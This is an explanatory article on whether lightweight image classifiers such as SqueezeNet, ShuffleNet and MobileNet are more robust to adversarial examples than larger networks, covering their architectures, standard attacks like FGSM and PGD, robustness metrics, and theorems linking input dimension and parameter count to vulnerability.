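# Are lightweight networks such as ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet more robust to adversarial examples than larger ones?

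## The networks, the attacks and the claim

Lightweight networks are image classifiers designed from the start to use few parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and little computation. Well-known families include SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet and MobileNet, which are intended for phones, drones and other devices with little memory or power. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Lightweight networks are not generally more robust to adversarial examples than larger networks, although some researchers and practitioners believe they are. Neither a low parameter count nor the special building blocks of these networks makes a classifier robust by itself. Small networks do better in some tests of undefended classifiers, but when engineers train networks to withstand attack, the larger network usually keeps more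 of its accuracy.

### How the networks stay small

A convolutional classifier passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a set of channels, which are grids of numbers (a colour photograph has three), and computes a new set by sliding small filters across them. In an ordinary, dense convolution, every filter spans all the input channels, so the number of weights in the layer is the number of input channels times the number of output channels times the area of the filter. A designer can make the network smaller by reducing one of those factors or by cutting some of the connections between input and output channels.

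Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016) designed SqueezeNet to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, with far fewer parameters. They replaced most 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which have a ninth of the weights, and reduced the number of channels that reach the remaining 3×3 filters. They also made the network lower the resolution of its grids later, because they expected larger grids to help accuracy.

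SqueezeNet's building block, the fire module, has two layers. A squeeze layer of 1×1 filters reduces the number of channels, then an expand layer applies 1×1 and 3×3 filters to the squeezed channels and concatenates their outputs. The first fire module takes in 96 channels, squeezes them to 16, and expands those to 128, half through 1×1 filters and half through 3×3 filters. Counting one bias per filter, it has 11,920 parameters, while a single dense 3×3 convolution from 96 channels to 128 would have 110,720. The network has eight fire modules between an opening and a closing convolution, and 1,248,424 parameters in total, about a fiftieth of AlexNet's. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, SqueezeNet's top prediction was correct 57.5% of the time, against 57.2% for AlexNet.

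ShuffleNet cuts connections instead. A group convolution splits a layer's channels into groups, and each output channel depends only on the inputs in its own group. A dense 1×1 convolution from 240 channels to 240 channels has 240 × 240 = 57,600 weights, while one with three groups of 80 channels has 3 × 80 × 80 = 19,200. A depthwise convolution is the extreme case, with one channel per group. On 240 channels, a 3×3 depthwise convolution has 2,160 weights, compared with 518,400 for the dense version.

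If several grouped layers follow one another with the same groups, information never crosses from one group to the next, and the network behaves like several thin networks side by side. *ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) solved this with the channel shuffle, a fixed reordering of the channels between layers. Suppose a layer has nine channels in three groups, (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). The shuffle writes the groups as the rows of a 3×3 table and reads the table column by column, which gives (1, 4, 7), (2, 5, 8) and (3, 6, 9). Each group in the next layer then receives one channel from every group in the previous layer. The shuffle has no weights and is the same for every image, and anyone who knows the design knows the order.

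In a ShuffleNet unit, a grouped 1×1 convolution narrows the channels to a quarter of the unit's width, the shuffle reorders them, a 3×3 depthwise convolution processes each channel separately, and a second grouped 1×1 convolution restores the width. The unit then adds its input to the result. For a unit 240 channels wide with three groups, the convolutions have 4,800 + 540 + 4,800 = 10,140 weights. The equivalent unit of ResNet, a standard family of large classifiers, uses dense convolutions throughout and would have 61,200.

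Zhang and colleagues used the computation saved by grouping to add channels to ShuffleNet, so it is not simply a thinner network. At roughly constant computation, the first stage of ShuffleNet units is 144 channels wide without grouping and 384 wide with eight groups. They chose grouping and the shuffle to improve accuracy on unaltered images. The shuffle lowered the classification error on ImageNet from 37.6% to 32.4% with eight groups, and from 34.5% to 32.6% with three. They did not aim for resistance to attack, and *Learning Robust and Lightweight Model through Separable Structured Transformations* (2021) makes the same observation about SqueezeNet, MobileNet and other compact designs.

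The later paper *ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measured running speed on real hardware and found that heavy grouping slows a network down by increasing memory traffic, so it made the 1×1 convolutions dense again. The V2 unit splits the channels in half, passes one half on unchanged, sends the other through a 1×1, a depthwise 3×3 and another 1×1 convolution, then joins the halves and shuffles the channels. An experiment on ShuffleNet V2 therefore involves the shuffle and depthwise convolution, but not the grouped 1×1 convolutions for which the first ShuffleNet is known.

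MobileNet pairs each 3×3 depthwise convolution with a dense 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels without a shuffle. MobileNet V2 also increases the number of channels before the depthwise step and reduces it afterwards.

PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the reference list for a software library that supplies ready-trained networks, gives these figures for the networks and two large classifiers, ResNet-152 and VGG-19, with AlexNet for comparison:

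| Network | Parameters (millions) | Computation per image (billions of operations) | Clean accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 58.1% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (standard width) | 2.3 | 0.14 | 69.4% |
| MobileNet V2 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 71.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 11.51 | 78.3% |
| AlexNet | 61.1 | 0.71 | 56.5% |
| VGG-19 | 143.7 | 19.63 | 72.4% |

VGG-19 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as SqueezeNet. But a network can be small in parameters or in computation, and these networks rank differently on the two measures. SqueezeNet has about half the parameters of ShuffleNet V2 but needs nearly six times the computation, slightly more than AlexNet. In *Small Neural Nets Are Beautiful* (2017), SqueezeNet's designers list the amount of computation it needs as a deficiency.

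Parameter count is also a rough guide to capacity, the range of functions that a network can represent. Within one design, a wider version has more capacity than a narrower one. But parameter count is not a reliable way to compare capacity across designs, as *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) warns, because a grouped layer, a dense layer and a fire module with the same number of weights represent different families of functions.

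These networks also differ in how they were trained. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for ResNet-152, and the set made with a newer training recipe has a clean accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 78.3% for the other. Anyone who attacks a downloaded small network and a downloaded large one is therefore comparing training recipes as well as sizes.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let *f* be a classifier that takes an image *x*, written as a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, and gives a score to each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Let *y* be the correct class. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of defended classifiers, define a successful adversarial perturbation as a list of changes δ such that

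argmax_c *f*(*x* + δ)_c ≠ *y*, with δ ∈ Δ.

In words, the class with the highest score after the change is not the correct one, and the change belongs to Δ, the set of changes the attacker may make. The definition makes sense only if Δ is small enough that the correct class stays the same, which excludes changes such as repainting a cat as a dog.

Most studies define Δ by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size they permit. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Each colour value usually has 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels.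 For ImageNet, RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

An attack budget is meaningful only if its norm is specified. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If an attacker changes each one by 8/255, the ℓ∞ size of the change is about 0.03 and its ℓ2 size is about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute how each input number affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images to the network and observe its outputs, or make adversarial examples on a different network and hope they also work on the target. The second method is called a transfer attack.

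A network may cope well with random noise, such as the grain in a photograph, and still fail completely under adversarial attack. A simple linear score shows why. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and all the weights have the same magnitude *w* but differ in sign. An attacker who moves every number by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by 3,072ε*w*. Random noise that moves every number by ε up or down mostly cancels itself, and typically shifts the score by about √3,072 × ε*w*, or 55ε*w*. The two changes look equally faint, but the attack moves the score about 55 times as far. RobustBench ranks networks separately on naturally occurring corruptions, using their average accuracy over types and severities of corruption, because no attacker is choosing the worst case.

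Robustness has yet another meaning in work on lightweight networks. Zhang, Ding and Liu (2025), in *Beyond ImageNet*, measured what they call cross-dataset robustness, meaning how high and even a design's accuracy is across datasets on different subjects. They trained eleven compact designs, including ShuffleNet and MobileNet, separately on seven datasets ranging from dog breeds to skin lesions. ShuffleNet scored 0.565 and MobileNet 0.706, against 0.962 for EfficientNet, another compact family. The experiment involved no attacks, so the figures are no evidence for or against the claim about adversarial examples.

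### How attackers search for one

White-box attacks change an image to increase the network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. Training reduces the same loss by adjusting the network's weights, which the attacks leave fixed.

The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, how much the loss would rise or fall with a tiny change to each number. The attacker then moves every number by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

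δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*)),

where *J* is the loss and θ stands for the network's weights. For a linear score this is the best possible ℓ∞ attack, as the calculation above suggests. The 2014 paper argues that real networks are close enough to linear for the same step to work on them. It takes one gradient computation per image. Its weakness is that the slope at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss a full budget away.

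Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each one. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*ₖ, *y*))),

where η is the step size and *P* is a projection that pulls any number that has strayed too far back to within ε of its original value, and into the valid range from 0 to 1. The search starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. With ε = 8/255 and a step of 2/255, PGD can reach the edge of the budget from the original image in four steps, and it uses the remaining steps to look for a worse point inside or along that edge. A PGD attack with many steps is usually much stronger than FGSM, and a network that survives only FGSM has not passed a demanding test.

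PGD can fail too. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) trace many of its failures to the fixed step size and to the usual choice of loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a network is very confident. This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead the attack although adversarial examples still exist. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the network's scores grow or shrink together. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times per image.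 Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

An attack's failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Determining exactly whether one exists is computationally intractable for networks of realistic size. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound. If the same PGD settings suit a large network but not a small one, the small network will look more robust only because the attack missed more of its adversarial examples.

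### Three ways to keep score

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of images on which the attack changes a correct answer into a wrong one. Studies should calculate it only over images that the network classified correctly before the attack, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does. Another approach is to record the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image, with no fixed budget. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, defines a network's robustness as the average size of these perturbations. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports their median size for several attacks and norms.

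These measures can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. Here is an invented case, with 100 test images and one attack at one budget:

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 60 | 80 |
| Of those, wrong under attack | 27 | 44 |
| Still correct under attack | 33 | 36 |
| Robust accuracy | 33% | 36% |
| Attack success rate | 45% | 55% |
| Median smallest perturbation, over images first classified correctly | above the budget | below the budget |

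The large network has the higher robust accuracy, but the small network has the lower attack success rate. The small network also has the larger median perturbation, since the attack succeeds within the budget on fewer than half of its correctly classified images and on more than half of the large network's. The measures disagree because the 40 images that the small network misclassifies without an attack count against it under robust accuracy but are excluded from the other two measures. Many of the images that only the large network classifies correctly are probably hard ones, close to the boundary between two classes, which makes them easy to attack.

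The clean accuracies of SqueezeNet and ResNet-152 are about 20 points apart, so a lower attack success rate for a lightweight network may mean little more than that it already misclassified the difficult images. One fair remedy is to score both networks only on images that both classify correctly. At the least, a study should report clean accuracy beside every other figure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for such tests, lists omitting clean accuracy among the flaws that can invalidate a result, along with being vague about what the attacker may do and assuming that the attacker does not know the defence.

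The choice of perturbation budget, ε, can also reverse a ranking. Two networks may lose accuracy at different rates as ε grows, so the one that is more accurate at 2/255 may be less accurate at 8/255. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) examined 22 publications from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. It recommends plotting the error against the budget over the whole range. If a study compares small and large networks at a single budget, its ranking may not hold at others.

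### One claim or several

How a network was trained matters at least as much as how it was built. Standard training minimises the average loss on unaltered images and includes no defence. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst images that an attacker could make from them. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) writes the objective as

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ∈S} ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ].

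In the inner problem, the attacker takes an image *x* with correct class *y* and looks for the permitted change δ that maximizes the loss ℓ. In the outer problem, the trainer looks for the weights θ that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over all the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the training program approximates the solution by attacking the current network at every step, usually with FGSM or PGD. It then updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used PGD for this and aimed to defend against white-box attackers. Training with PGD is slow because each update needs several extra gradient computations.

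Network size may affect robustness differently under standard and adversarial training. Standard training only requires a network to classify each training image correctly, without constraining its predictions on nearby inputs, whereas adversarial training requires correct predictions throughout a small region around each image. This is a harder function to fit, and a small network may lack the capacity for it.

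The belief that lightweight networks are robust also combines separate ideas about the cause. One is that ShuffleNet's channel shuffle scatters a perturbation before it can build up. Some defences, such as the one in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), shuffle the pixels of an image with a secret key, but ShuffleNet's order is public. Another idea is that grouping stops a disturbance in one group from spreading to the others within the same layer. The most common idea is that having fewer parameters helps, because a simpler network computes a smoother function or has fewer weaknesses to exploit.

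Each network can test a different set of these ideas. SqueezeNet has neither groups nor a shuffle, so its results are evidence only about the number of parameters. MobileNet adds depthwise convolution. The original ShuffleNet combines few parameters, grouped 1×1 convolutions, depthwise convolutions and a shuffle. If it beats ResNet-152 in some test, that result alone doesn't show which of these features is responsible.

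An experimenter could isolate the effect of shuffling by training the same network with and without the shuffle and attacking both. Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison for clean accuracy. Isolating grouping is harder, because adding groups reduces the parameter count if the width is fixed and widens the network if the computation is fixed. The cleanest test of parameter count compares narrow and wide versions of one design trained with the same recipe. Compression, which shrinks a finished network by removing or rounding its weights, may not have the same effects as designing a small network from the start.

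Published results support the parameter version of the claim for both standard and adversarial training. For standard training, *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* reports that simpler networks were more robust on medical images, although *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* reports that lightweight networks failed almost completely on images of the same general kind. For adversarial training, *ATRAS* (2021) concludes that smaller networks "recover more" than larger ones after an attack. This conclusion comes from tests with FGSM, the one-step attack, and recovery means a return to the network's accuracy before the attack. A small network that starts with lower clean accuracy has less to regain, so it can recover fully and still classify fewer attacked images correctly than a large network that recovers only partly.

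## What channel shuffling and group convolution do to a perturbation

Algebra shows that a channel shuffle by itself neither shrinks a perturbation nor hides it from a white-box attacker. A group convolution keeps a perturbation within its channel group for one layer, but its structure doesn't guarantee that it amplifies the perturbation less than a dense convolution would. Both operations also influence which function the network learns, and only experiments can show how that affects robustness.

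### The shuffle as a matrix

At each position in the grid, the shuffle multiplies the list *h* of all channel values by the same permutation matrix *P*, a square table with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. *Dynamic Shuffle* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2023) writes the shuffle as this matrix multiplication.

If four channels are in two groups, (1, 2) and (3, 4), the shuffle puts them in the order (1, 3, 2, 4), so the rows of the permutation matrix *P* are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1).

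Suppose that an attack on the image has changed these four channels by δ = (0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.2). Matrix multiplication is linear, so

*P*(*h* + δ) = *Ph* + *P*δ,

and the change after the shuffle is *P*δ = (0.3, 0, −0.1, 0.2). These are the same four numbers in a different order. The largest is still 0.3 and the Euclidean length is still √0.14, or about 0.37. The same holds for every p-norm, which is defined as

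‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … )^(1/p),

because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Reordering does not affect the ℓ∞ norm either.

The shuffle also loses no information, because multiplying by the transposed matrix *P*ᵀ puts every channel back in its place, so *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity. In the example, *P* swaps channels 2 and 3, and a second swap undoes the first.

The shuffle also reorders gradients without changing their values. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shuffled channels, the chain rule gives *P*ᵀ*g* as the gradient with respect to the unshuffled ones. With *g* = (2, −1, 4, 0.5), the result is (2, 4, −1, 0.5), so each value returns to its original channel. Zhang and colleagues, who designed ShuffleNet, point out that the shuffle is differentiable. Training the network requires this property, and so do the FGSM and PGD attacks.

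You can remove the shuffle without changing the network's output by reordering the next layer's weights. If that layer has weights *W*, it computes *WPh*, and *WP* is *W* with its columns in a different order. A shuffle followed by a group convolution is therefore a convolution whose groups read from scattered channels instead of neighbouring ones. Zhang and colleagues draw the two versions side by side as equivalent.

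This depends on the channel order being fixed, as it is in ShuffleNet. Gong and colleagues built a variant that chooses the order separately for each image to improve accuracy. There, a small perturbation could change the order itself, making the change after the shuffle larger than the change before it. Choosing the order also involves a rounding step whose gradient the training program can only approximate, which could make a gradient attack less effective.

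### Groups as blocks

A group convolution is a dense convolution with many of its weights fixed at zero. *Interleaved Group Convolutions for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2017) writes the group convolution's weights as a block-diagonal matrix, with one block for each group and zeros everywhere else. For four channels in two groups, a grouped 1×1 convolution has a 2×2 block *A* for channels 1 and 2 and a 2×2 block *B* for channels 3 and 4.

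The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch the Euclidean length of an input. For a linear layer this is also its Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can magnify a change. To find it for a grouped layer, split the perturbation into its parts δ₁, δ₂, …, one for each group, and let *s*₁, *s*₂, … be the spectral norms of the blocks *W*₁, *W*₂, …. The groups do not interact, so

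‖*W*δ‖² = ‖*W*₁δ₁‖² + ‖*W*₂δ₂‖² + … ≤ *s*₁²‖δ₁‖² + *s*₂²‖δ₂‖² + … ≤ *s*ₘₐₓ²‖δ‖².

The spectral norm of the layer is the largest norm among its blocks. An attacker who could put the whole perturbation into that block's group, in the block's worst direction, would amplify it by this amount. For example, let block *A* have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let block *B* have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their norms are 3 and √2, so the layer's norm is 3. The layer turns the perturbation (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) into (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0), which is three times as long, and channels 3 and 4 stay at zero.

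The same reasoning applies to larger filters, except that each block also includes the neighbouring positions. In a depthwise convolution, each block contains one channel.

Grouping does not contain an attack for long, even though a single grouped convolution leaves some channels untouched. ShuffleNet begins with an ordinary 3×3 convolution from the three colours to 24 channels, and its designers left the next 1×1 convolution ungrouped. A change to one pixel can therefore reach every channel before the first grouped 1×1 convolution. After that, the shuffle is meant to carry information between groups. Gorbunov, Yudin and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Group and Shuffle* how many grouped layers, with suitable shuffles between them, it takes before every output can depend on every input. For *r* groups of *b* channels the number is 1 + ⌈log_b *r*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, so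 240 channels in three groups of 80 need two layers.

### Why fewer connections do not mean less magnification

Grouped layers don't necessarily magnify perturbations less than dense ones. Deleting every connection between groups in an existing dense layer leaves only its diagonal blocks and can't increase its spectral norm. But a grouped layer starts with its own random weights, which under common practice are larger than a dense layer's.

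He initialisation, the usual way to set a network's starting weights, gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. This keeps signals from fading or exploding as they pass through many layers. In a dense 1×1 convolution on 240 channels, the weights have a standard deviation of √(2/240), or 0.091. With three groups, each neuron has 80 inputs, so the standard deviation rises to √(2/80), or 0.158.

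On average, the increase exactly offsets the missing connections. In a dense layer with *c* inputs and *c* outputs, each output has an expected squared change of (2/*c*)‖δ‖², so the total over all outputs is 2‖δ‖². In a grouped layer with *n* channels per group, the total for the first group is *n* × (2/*n*)‖δ₁‖² = 2‖δ₁‖², where δ₁ is the part of δ that enters that group. Adding up the groups gives 2‖δ‖² again.

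The worst case is similar. By a standard result on random matrices, a large *m* × *m* matrix of independent entries with typical size *s* has a spectral norm of about 2*s*√*m*. For the dense layer this is 2 × √(2/*c*) × √*c*, or about 2.8. For each block of the grouped layer it is 2 × √(2/*n*) × √*n*, also about 2.8. If the grouped layer had kept the dense layer's smaller weights, its norm would have been about 1.6. The estimate is rougher for very small blocks, and when there are many of them, the largest norm can exceed it by chance.

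### The theorem on input dimension

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extend this kind of argument to whole networks. They start with a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as linear near the image. Under this approximation, an ℓ∞ perturbation of small size ε can raise the loss by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's *d* entries, one for each number in the image.

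Their theorem makes the following assumptions about a network built from linear connections and ReLUs (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero):

- A ReLU follows every neuron after the input and blocks half of the signals, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path passes through the same layer twice.
- The weights have the mean and variance of He initialisation.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.
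- Every input number has the same pattern of paths to the output, as measured by the number of inputs to each neuron along the way. Convolutional networks nearly satisfy this, except at the edges of the image.

Under these assumptions, the Euclidean length of each class score's gradient does not depend on the number of input values, *d*, while the gradient's entries shrink in proportion to 1/√*d*. An ℓ∞ attack adds up *d* of these entries, so its effect grows in proportion to √*d*. The same growth holds for other ℓₚ attacks if the budget allows the same typical change per pixel. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, so an untrained network should be about seven times as vulnerable on it.

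The proof works by counting paths. The gradient of a score with respect to one input number is a sum over all active paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Squaring this sum and averaging over random weights removes the cross terms between different paths. A neuron with *k* inputs contributes a factor of 2/*k* for the weight and 1/2 for the ReLU, which multiply to 1/*k*. This is also the probability of each step in a random walk that moves backwards from the output and picks among a neuron's *k* inputs with equal chance. The walk must end at some input number, so the probabilities of all the endpoints add up to 1, however the network is wired. By symmetry, each of the *d* input numbers receives 1/*d*.

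Grouping gives no advantage at this stage because the number of paths cancels out. A dense layer has 240 backward paths with a factor of 1/240 each, and a grouped layer has 80 with a factor of 1/80 each, so the factors add up to 1 in both. The number of parameters also cancels out. The shuffle changes where the paths lead but not how many inputs a neuron has.

The theorem does not strictly apply to ShuffleNet or ResNet-152, because both have residual connections, which add a unit's input to its output and do not follow He initialisation. ShuffleNet also has no ReLU after its depthwise convolutions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say the principles extend naturally to residual networks, but do not prove it.

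Average pooling, which replaces a patch of values with their mean, can make a network more robust. Its fixed weights are smaller than He initialisation would give, which dampens the gradient. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 20 small networks for each of three ways of reducing resolution, the networks with average pooling were more robust than those with strided convolutions or max pooling, at nearly the same clean accuracy. The gain was smaller than the theory predicted. Structure can therefore affect robustness, but average pooling is not specific to lightweight networks.

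### Input dimension after training

Training breaks the assumption of random, independent weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction experimentally. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks at each size. Vulnerability to PGD still grew with √*d*, while clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this growth and, when strong enough, eliminated it, but accuracy had already started to fall by that point. A similar experiment with real high-resolution photographs in 12 classes showed essentially the same dependence on dimension.

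These results support the theorem's claim about input size. They offer much less support for its claim about structure, because the networks had the same number of parameters and nearly the same design at every input size. They don't show whether trained networks of different designs remain equally vulnerable, and other theorems deal with parameter count directly. The perturbation budget was also tiny, 0.08% of the pixel range or about a fifth of one colour level, and a first-order estimate works best at that scale.

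Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, varied image size across several network designs, including ResNet-50 and the lightweight MobileNetV3-Small. They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which kept the subject the same, and trained a separate network for each size. They used three datasets: vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to trace to one of ten image generators. Across all sizes, datasets, designs and defences, they trained 192 networks.

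For each network they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that sufficed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. A lower figure means a more vulnerable network. These are the results for standard training, in millionths, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Network and images | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small, food | 12.5 | 3.01 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
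| ResNet-50, food | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| MobileNetV3-Small, generators | 7.50 | 0.97 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| ResNet-50, generators | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.082 | 0.053 |

On food images, the size of the change that fooled MobileNetV3-Small fell about 28-fold from the smallest images to the largest, and the change that fooled ResNet-50 fell about eightfold. On generated images, the drop was about 92-fold for MobileNetV3-Small and 132-fold for ResNet-50. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues picked the most robust network at each image size, with defences included, the drop was still about sixfold on food images and more than 20-fold on generated images.

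The √*d* law predicts a 39-fold fall in this measure, since the larger images have 39 times as many numbers. Some of the observed falls were larger and some smaller, so the direction agrees with the theorem but the exact rate does not. The experiments were not designed to test the law, and the researchers leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the images or the networks.

Image size made more difference than the choice between these two standard-trained networks. At 64 pixels they were almost equally vulnerable. At 400 pixels ResNet-50 was nearly four times as robust as MobileNetV3-Small on food by this measure, while MobileNetV3-Small was about one and a half times as robust as ResNet-50 on generated pictures. If a small network is tested on smaller images than a large one, any apparent advantage it has may therefore come from the image size rather than the network.

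### What the algebra leaves open

The shuffle preserves the size of a perturbation but changes which weights multiply it next, which can change how much the next layer amplifies it. In the four-channel example, the first layer, with blocks *A* and *B*, turned (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) into (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0). Suppose a second layer has the same blocks, and ignore the ReLU between them. Without a shuffle, *A* triples the perturbation again, to nine times its original length. With a shuffle, the second layer receives (0.3, 0, 0.3, 0) and produces (0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which is 5.6 times the original length.

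If the blocks in the second layer are swapped so that *B* comes first, the two layers can magnify a perturbation by at most 4.2 without a shuffle, but with a shuffle they still magnify this one by 5.6. Whether the shuffle helps or hurts therefore depends on the weights. A real network learns its weights with the shuffle already in place, so the shuffle could also have an indirect effect in either direction.

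Searches found no published experiment that removes only the shuffle and measures robust accuracy. Researchers have run controlled tests of grouped layers, but those tests do not isolate the effect of the shuffle.

The nearest substitute is an experiment by Gorbunov and colleagues, who replaced one shuffle with another. They used LipConvnet-15, whose layers cannot increase the Euclidean length of a perturbation. A prediction is therefore provably safe if the top class's score is far enough ahead that no perturbation of the allowed size can close the gap. The resulting certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

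On CIFAR-100, the version with four groups and a shuffle had almost three-quarters fewer parameters than the dense version (6.81 million against 24.1 million), with practically no difference in accuracy. Clean accuracy went from 43.15% in the dense version to 43.48%, and certified accuracy from 29.18% to 29.26%.

The choice of shuffle did affect accuracy. This network's activation function compares channels in pairs, and the best shuffle moved each pair as a unit. An ordinary shuffle, which separated the pairs, lowered clean accuracy to 40.46% and certified accuracy to 26.18%. Both fell by about three points, which suggests that this shuffle made the network a worse classifier in general. With a different activation function, the ordinary shuffle did better on both measures (39.72% and 25.96%, against 37.99% and 24.19% for the paired shuffle).

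However, LipConvnet's layers preserve length by design, so the experiment could not show the kind of indirect effect in the four-channel example, where a shuffle changes how much two successive layers magnify a perturbation. An ordinary ShuffleNet doesn't have this constraint, so the effect could occur there.

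## Theorems on parameter count and robustness

Theory does not settle whether small networks are more robust than large ones. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness suggests that small networks are less robust, because a network that fits noisy training data cannot be smooth unless it has a very large number of parameters. Other theorems suggest the opposite, because extra parameters increase the error under attack in some simplified models. Most of these results apply to different situations, and none predicts how a trained ShuffleNet will compare with a trained ResNet.

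### The law of robustness

Here, a smooth network is one with a small Lipschitz constant. Suppose the sign of a two-class network's output gives the class. If the network outputs 0.6 and its Lipschitz constant is 2, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can change the prediction.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered *n* training examples with *d* input numbers each and a family of networks with *p* parameters. They proved that, with high probability, every network in the family that fits the labels more closely than the noise level satisfies

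Lip(*f*) ≥ *C* · *a* · √(*nd*/*p*), up to logarithmic factors.

Here *C* is a constant and *a* is the amount by which the mean squared training error falls below the noise level. Wu, Huang and Zhang restate the assumptions in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022):

- The labels contain noise, so even someone who knew the true pattern could not predict them exactly. The noise level σ² is the average variance of a label given its input.
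- The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in *n* and *d*.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant *L* strays from its average by *t* or more with probability at most 2 exp(−*dt*²/(2*cL*²)), where *c* is a constant. Gaussian inputs scaled to a typical length of 1 have this property.

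Fitting *n* noisy labels takes roughly *n* parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as the dataset grows takes roughly *nd*, where *d* is the input dimension. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, *nd* is about 154 million.

### Why a smooth fit needs so many parameters

The proof starts by writing each label as *y*ᵢ = *g*(*x*ᵢ) + *z*ᵢ, where *g* is the true pattern and *z*ᵢ is noise. The training error then splits into three terms:

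(1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*ᵢ))² − (2/*n*) Σ *z*ᵢ(*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*ᵢ)) + (1/*n*) Σ *z*ᵢ².

The last term is close to σ² and the first cannot be negative. If the total is below σ² − *a*, the average of *z*ᵢ(*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*ᵢ)) must be at least about *a*/2. The true pattern *g* is independent of the noise, so the average of *z*ᵢ*g*(*x*ᵢ) is close to zero. The network's outputs must therefore correlate with the noise.

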